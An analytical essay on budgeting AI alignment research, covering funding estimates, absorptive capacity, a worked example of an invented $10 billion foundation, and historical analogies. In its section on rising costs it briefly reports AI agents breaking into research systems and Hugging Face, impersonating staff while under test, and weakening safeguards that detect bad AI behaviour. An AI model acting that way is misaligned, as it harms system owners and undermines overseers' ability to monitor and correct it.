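| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | A judgment about priorities |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Trustworthy AI and European competitiveness | Cost of a large laboratory |
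| Jones, 2025 | At least 1% of US GDP a year; 15.8% in the main case | Lower the risk of extinction | Value of the lives at risk |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2025 | At least 10% of consumption a year, forever | Remove the risk entirely | Value of a safe future |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% of compute | Safety as AI becomes more capable | Safety costs of nuclear plants |
| The Counterfactual, 2026 | Billions of dollars | Laws on AI safety and a larger field | Prices of media and campaigns, and salaries |

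### Whether money is the constraint

Some people use these figures to argue that the field is hugely underfunded. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) bases its gap of more than three orders of magnitude ("OOMs") on Jones's estimates. The New York Times article similarly calculates that McAleese's $100 million was 0.03% of what Jones could justify. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment colossal.

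The size of the gap depends heavily on how current spending is counted. If the benchmark is $310 billion a year, it is about 3,000 times McAleese's figure but about 170 times Manifund's total for 2026. Including company spending would narrow the gap further. Because the gap is between what safety is worth and what people spend on it, it shows underfunding only if more money would lower the risk enough to justify the expense.

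How companies divide their own resources is better evidence of neglect. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in these roles looks tiny next to spending on making AI more powerful. That comparison doesn't depend on the value of a life, but it can't show what the right proportion would be.

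Others think people are now scarcer than money. In their view, the limit is absorptive capacity, or how much a field can usefully spend in a given period with its existing people and organizations. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The Counterfactual estimates that the field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, the people who find projects and decide which to fund.

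PierreChuzeville modeled what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders began giving away much more of their wealth. In the central scenario, funding available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. About $20 billion builds up by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. PierreChuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that it depends on company valuations and when the owners can sell their shares.

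The scenario already looks cautious in one respect, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could use well in 2028, according to the model. The two figures don't quite conflict, since PierreChuzeville counts a narrower field and some of the commitments will take years to spend. Still, Coefficient Giving has increased its commitments about sixfold in two years and has found that the amount the field can use well can change quickly.

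It is harder to tell whether the extra money is as useful as the earlier money. The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same while his team tripled both its staff and its grants. This is weak evidence, because his team chose those grants and the results of most are years away. Some people in the field fear that a sudden, large increase in funding could do harm by paying for work that makes AI more capable.

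Money can also relieve some shortages faster than others. A laboratory with good researchers can use a larger compute budget almost at once, and a high salary can bring in an experienced engineer within months. But it takes years to train a research leader or learn which approaches work. Coefficient Giving says that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. On that view, low absorptive capacity is a reason to start spending early, though not to spend $300 billion in the first year.

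The Counterfactual argues that the main constraint is the law. Companies can ignore even a successful safety technique if it is expensive to use and nothing requires them to adopt it. That is a good argument for spending on policy as well as research, since a research budget doesn't cover getting companies to adopt the results. But a law can only require companies to use methods that exist, and researchers have not yet found methods that work for AI much more capable than people.

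## Applying the record to an alignment budget

None of the published sums is a forecast of the cost of solving alignment, but a funder can work out what a given sum might buy. Suppose a foundation offers $10 billion over ten years to solve alignment. The foundation, its plans and its judgments about difficulty are invented, so the results illustrate a method rather than estimate the real cost. The sum would be large for safety research but small for the AI industry. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

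### Dividing the $10 billion

The foundation's planners can estimate the cost of much of the work. They want 300 researchers and engineers to build tools and study existing AI models. At $1 million each a year, including overhead, the staff cost $3 billion over the decade. They add $2.4 billion for computing and $0.6 billion for outside organizations to run an agreed set of safety tests on each major new model. Together, these items make up a fixed program of $6 billion.

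The other $4 billion funds a search for ways to make AI reliably pursue the aims people intend when it is much more capable than they are. This money also goes to salaries and computers, so the planners can easily price one year of the search, but nobody knows how many years it will take.

The fixed program has a known method, so the planners can correct its estimate with the NASA uplifts of 32% for P50 and 88% for P80. The $6 billion becomes $7.9 billion at P50 and $11.3 billion at P80. On the same curve, the fixed program alone has a 28% chance of using up the whole $10 billion.

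An uplift would be meaningless for the search, so the planners use the log-uniform model of unknown difficulty. They judge that the world has already spent $2 billion on relevant research. They also see a 40% chance of a solution by the time the total reaches $200 billion, which allows for the possibility that no solution exists. The chance that another $4 billion produces one is then

0.4 × ln((2 + 4) ÷ 2) ÷ ln(100) = 0.095, or 9.5%.

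If the fixed program costs $7.9 billion, however, the search gets only $2.1 billion and its chance falls to about 6%.

| Total budget | Fixed program | Search | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, uncorrected | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.5% |
| $10 billion, fixed program at P50 | $7.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 6% |
| $15.3 billion, fixed program at P80 | $11.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.5% |
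| $29.3 billion, fixed program at P80 | $11.3 billion | $18.0 billion | 20% |

The foundation began with a plan to solve alignment for $10 billion. It now has a 72% chance of completing the fixed program within that sum. If it pays for the fixed program first, its chance of a solution, averaged over the whole range of costs, is about 5%. No budget in the range the planners considered gives a 50% chance of a solution (a P50 budget), since they estimate a 40% chance even at $200 billion.

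The 9.5% depends heavily on the planners' two judgments. If they counted $10 billion of past spending as relevant, and still saw a 40% chance of success before total spending grew a hundredfold, the search's chance of success would be 3%. If they counted only $200 million, it would be 26%. To be honest about this uncertainty, the planners would report the range, since they have no good way to choose a single figure.

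If other funders spend $20 billion on the same research over the decade, the chance that somebody finds a solution rises to 22%, but the foundation's $4 billion accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points of that. This might still be a good use of money, because paying $4 billion for 1.5 points is equivalent to paying about $275 billion for a certain solution, which is less than Jones thinks the United States should spend each year on AI risk.

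### Closer comparison cases

Information technology projects are a closer comparison than spacecraft for a program of salaries, computing and tests. In Flyvbjerg's data, most of them finished slightly under budget, but 18% had overruns that averaged 447%. On that record, the fixed program would probably cost about $5.5 billion but could cost $33 billion. No foundation would pay $33 billion for 300 staff and computing, and it could avoid doing so by capping its payroll and computing bill each year, much as Congress limited the genome project's spending.

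The closest cases for the search are earlier attempts to produce machine intelligence. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its researchers planned to spend ten years developing computers that would reason by logic, using many processors at once. According to early accounts, the government would pay about $450 million, or roughly ¥100 billion at the time, and companies would contribute at least as much.

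The government spent about ¥55 billion, a little over half of the planned amount. In dollars, it spent more than $400 million, which seems close to the plan only because the yen nearly doubled in value over the decade. The researchers built computers with hundreds of processors and roughly reached the low end of their speed target. They did not produce the applications in the early plans, such as a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. The project advanced a branch of programming but failed commercially, partly because ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers wanted special machines for logic.

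Cyc began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American computer companies had set up partly to compete with Japan. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, wanted people to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules until a computer knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the early 2020s the project had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and accumulated about 30 million rules and facts. Cyc found some business and government customers, but it never became able to learn most things by reading.

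| | Fifth Generation | Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | About ¥100 billion from the government over ten years | 350 person-years, or about $35 million at the project's later average cost |
| Actual | About ¥55 billion | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million |
| Ratio of actual to planned | About 0.55 | About 5.7 |
| Outcome | Built the computers but not the promised applications | A very large knowledge base that still depended on people |

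The Fifth Generation project didn't produce what its planners set out to build, so its low ratio does not mean they overestimated the cost. The missing money was not the only reason it fell short. Computers eventually translated well by learning from enormous numbers of examples instead of reasoning with rules that people had written. Another ¥45 billion would mostly have paid for more work on the less successful approach. The foundation runs the same risk if it commits the whole $4 billion search budget to whichever approach looks best in the first year.

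Cyc resembles alignment more closely. Lenat's team tried to write down what people know about the world, and some alignment researchers have hoped to write down what people value. The work per entry in Cyc fell about 20-fold, although many later entries were probably simpler than the rules Lenat had in mind. The estimate still failed because the number of entries rose 120-fold, which increased the total work, and even that many entries weren't enough.

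Neither case can be used to calculate a probability for alignment. Both are famous partly because they disappointed people, and so is the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993. In the first two cases, researchers were also trying to build something useful to sell, so they could see fairly soon whether their systems worked. An alignment method could appear to work for years and then fail on a more capable model.

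### Whether costs could fall as they did in gene sequencing

The Human Genome Project stayed close to its budget because sequencing became much cheaper. AI is getting cheaper even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark test fell about 13-fold a year, roughly four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing. In early 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

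This could save the foundation a lot of money on work that stays the same. Suppose the planners budgeted $240 million a year for computing because they expected to run the same experiments every year at the same price. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the second year would cost $18 million, the third $1.4 million, and the whole decade about $260 million instead of $2.4 billion. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even if it fell 4.7-fold a year from the start, the decade would cost about $305 million.

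Moving the $2.1 billion saved into the search would raise its chance of success only from 9.5% to 12%. The saving would also disappear if researchers used each year's best model. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. Matching the performance of older models keeps getting cheaper, but this matters less to alignment researchers than to most users, because alignment researchers need to study the newest systems.

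The saving could be much larger if AI does the research itself, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish research work without human help. The table gives these estimates as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

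| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. From August 1 to October 18, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An alignment budget should therefore estimate savings separately for each kind of task, since one average would be too high for some and too low for others.

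The agents are also still a large expense. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, about what a senior researcher earns. At that rate, agents for the foundation's 300 staff would cost $1.8 billion over the decade, three quarters of the computing budget. The heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI used at least $23,000 worth a day. Prices per task can fall quickly while the total bill rises, because people find more tasks to delegate.

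All these figures also cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. The search for a solution depends on knowing which tasks would lead to one, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticize the agents' judgment about research. That weakness may not last, because although the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they said AI had helped produce key ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

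If AI made each dollar spent on the search ten times as productive, the $4 billion would have a 26% chance of success instead of 9.5%. This gain is bigger than any the foundation could get by reallocating its budget. It is also the least certain, because it requires AI to get better at the part of the work that people understand least.

### Why better AI could also raise the cost

More capable models can do safety work, but they also create more of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had broken into its research systems. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI staff put 77% more work into safety and alignment in September than in January. OpenAI attributed the increase partly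 to the aftermath of another incident that July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Even routine safety tests may become harder to price. In October 2026, an outside company was testing AI agents for alignment when the agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. No private data leaked. The foundation's $0.6 billion testing budget assumes that evaluators already know how to run tests safely, but testing each more capable model could require stronger isolation, more monitoring and more time.

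Checking the results of research may also stay expensive. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update old scientific programs. The agents did much of the programming, but people had to spend more of their time checking the results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

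Mathematicians can write many proofs in a form that a computer checks, which makes verification much cheaper. Alignment researchers have no equivalent. They can check that an experiment ran correctly, but not that its result will hold for a system nobody has built yet. If an AI did the work, they may not be able to trust it either. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behavior by AI. Someone who uses AI for alignment research needs some confidence that the AI is already aligned, or has to pay people to check its work closely.

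Suppose human checking makes up 30% of the search's cost and never gets cheaper. Even if AI did everything else for free, the same results would cost 30% as much as before. The $4 billion would buy what $13.3 billion would have bought before, and the chance of success would be 18%. If checking made up 70% of the cost, the chance would be about 12%. The foundation should find out early how much of its researchers' time goes to checking, because that share limits how much cheaper AI can make the work.

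### Where the analogy is weakest

Alignment has no agreed test of completion, unlike the bomb and the genome sequence. Researchers can show that a model behaved well in every test they tried, but not how it would behave in situations they did not test, or if it could tell it was being tested. Good scores can also mislead people about much simpler matters. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

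The model of unknown difficulty assumes that researchers will recognize a solution when they find one. If they can't, they may stop too early or keep paying after they have succeeded. Suppose the search has a 9.5% chance of finding a real solution, and in a fifth of the other cases researchers wrongly believe they have found one. They would then announce a false solution 18% of the time, so about two thirds of announced solutions would be false. A convincing test is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make a solution more likely, and part of the budget should fund one from the start.

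Kennedy chose Apollo's deadline, and a later landing would still have been a success. Alignment researchers, by contrast, need a method before companies build AI that is dangerous without one, and nobody knows when that will be. If companies build it in five years, the foundation will have spent only half of the search money, and the chance of a solution in time will be 6% instead of 9.5%. Spending faster would help only if enough good researchers are available.

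AI could both speed up alignment research and bring the deadline closer. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably because of help from AI. The effect on the foundation's chances depends on what else speeds up by that amount. The table assumes the deadline was originally ten years away.

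| What becomes 1.9 times faster | Time until the deadline | Chance of a solution in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Alignment research only | 10 years | 14% |
| Both alignment research and AI progress | 5.3 years | 9.5% |
| AI progress only | 5.3 years | 6% |

The bottom row is a real possibility because AI helps most with clearly defined tasks, and much of alignment research is not clearly defined. A slowdown in AI development would have the opposite effect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. If they did, the research funded by the same $4 billion would have more time to produce results. This could matter more than the foundation's whole budget, and it would cost the foundation nothing.

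Finally, alignment researchers' target keeps changing as companies release new models, whereas the human genome stayed the same length while people sequenced it. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ten more years at that pace would add 140 points, more than 13 times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and its much more capable o3, released seven months later. Methods that work on today's models may still work after such a change, or researchers may have to start again several times, and the foundation can't find out in advance which will happen.

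### Whether any past program is comparable

Some people object that these differences make the historical record irrelevant, because no past program is comparable. No earlier program tried to control something that might become more capable than the people running it, and none could hope that the thing it was studying would do most of the research. Applying an uplift from space missions, or a curve fitted to someone's guesses, might make the budget look more precise than it is.

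The objection is right about the probabilities, since an invented foundation's result is no reason to believe that a real $4 billion search has a 9.5% chance of success. But rejecting every comparison doesn't make the original $10 billion figure any more reliable, and it leaves the funder with only the planners' inside view.

Comparisons are also more useful for parts of a program than for the whole. People have built many computing centers, run many test programs and paid many researchers, so past costs can inform estimates for the fixed program. For the search, the main lesson of the older cases is that the estimate should be a range, because novelty is a reason to doubt any single figure, including a very large one. Estimation errors have tended to be larger for more novel work, so if alignment is newer than anything before it, its range should be wider than past ranges. The range should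 also extend downward, because AI might make the work far cheaper than any earlier research.

### What a checkable estimate would state

People could check an alignment estimate later if its authors wrote down six things before spending the money. The foundation might write the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Methods for making AI reliably pursue intended aims, up to a stated level of capability; excludes policy, misuse and persuading companies to adopt the methods |
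| Completion test | Independent testers spend six months trying to make new models pursue other aims, and fail by a standard agreed in advance |
| Price basis | 2026 dollars for salaries; computing in both dollars and a stated physical unit |
| Range | Fixed program: $7.9 billion at P50 and $11.3 billion at P80. Search: a 6% chance of success for $2.1 billion and 20% for $18 billion |
| Milestones | By the end of year three, researchers find 9 of 10 hidden aims that another team has deliberately trained into test models |
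| Conditions for stopping | A cost limit for the fixed program, and a review of the search after two missed milestones |

The scope needs to specify a level of capability because models keep improving. If a new model passes that level, the foundation should report whether the methods worked up to that point and publish a second estimate for the next stage of work alongside the first.

The completion test should use models that the program's researchers haven't seen, and the foundation should pay the testers regardless of the result they report. The test can't prove that a model is safe, and this limitation should be stated in the estimate. The test would still be much better than asking the researchers whether they have finished.

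The price basis is harder to state for computing than for salaries. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A promise of ten times as much computing could therefore mean very different amounts of equipment unless the estimate specifies the unit. The price basis should also list other contributors, since companies may supply computers or staff that don't appear in the foundation's accounts.

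The range should come with the reference class and the judgments behind it, so that readers can substitute their own. A single figure would almost certainly be wrong even for the fixed program, since only 19 of the 112 NASA missions Smart studied finished within 10% of their budgets in either direction.

Milestones should test whether the researchers are learning what they need to know, because a program can meet its hiring plan and publish many papers without getting closer to a solution. They should also help the foundation tell a bad approach from a hard problem, which Wu shows can look the same from outside. If one team misses its milestone while others using different methods reach theirs, its approach is probably at fault. If every team fails at the same step, the problem is probably harder than the planners thought, and they should lower their estimate of the whole search's chance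 of success.

The two parts of the budget need different stopping rules. Smart points out that someone who buys a stock can lose only what they paid, whereas a NASA project can cost many times its budget. The fixed program is like the NASA project, so it needs a firm limit, such as a review at $8 billion and no more money after $11 billion without a new decision. Search grants are more like stocks, because the foundation can lose only the amount of each grant. It can afford to fund many approaches that will probably fail, as long as it doesn't keep renewing them out of habit.

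The estimate should also name who will decide whether a condition has been met. The researchers know the work best, but their jobs depend on it continuing, and the foundation's managers may not want to admit that they spent billions on the wrong approach. An outside panel with a fixed term and access to all the results would have less reason than either group to keep the work going.
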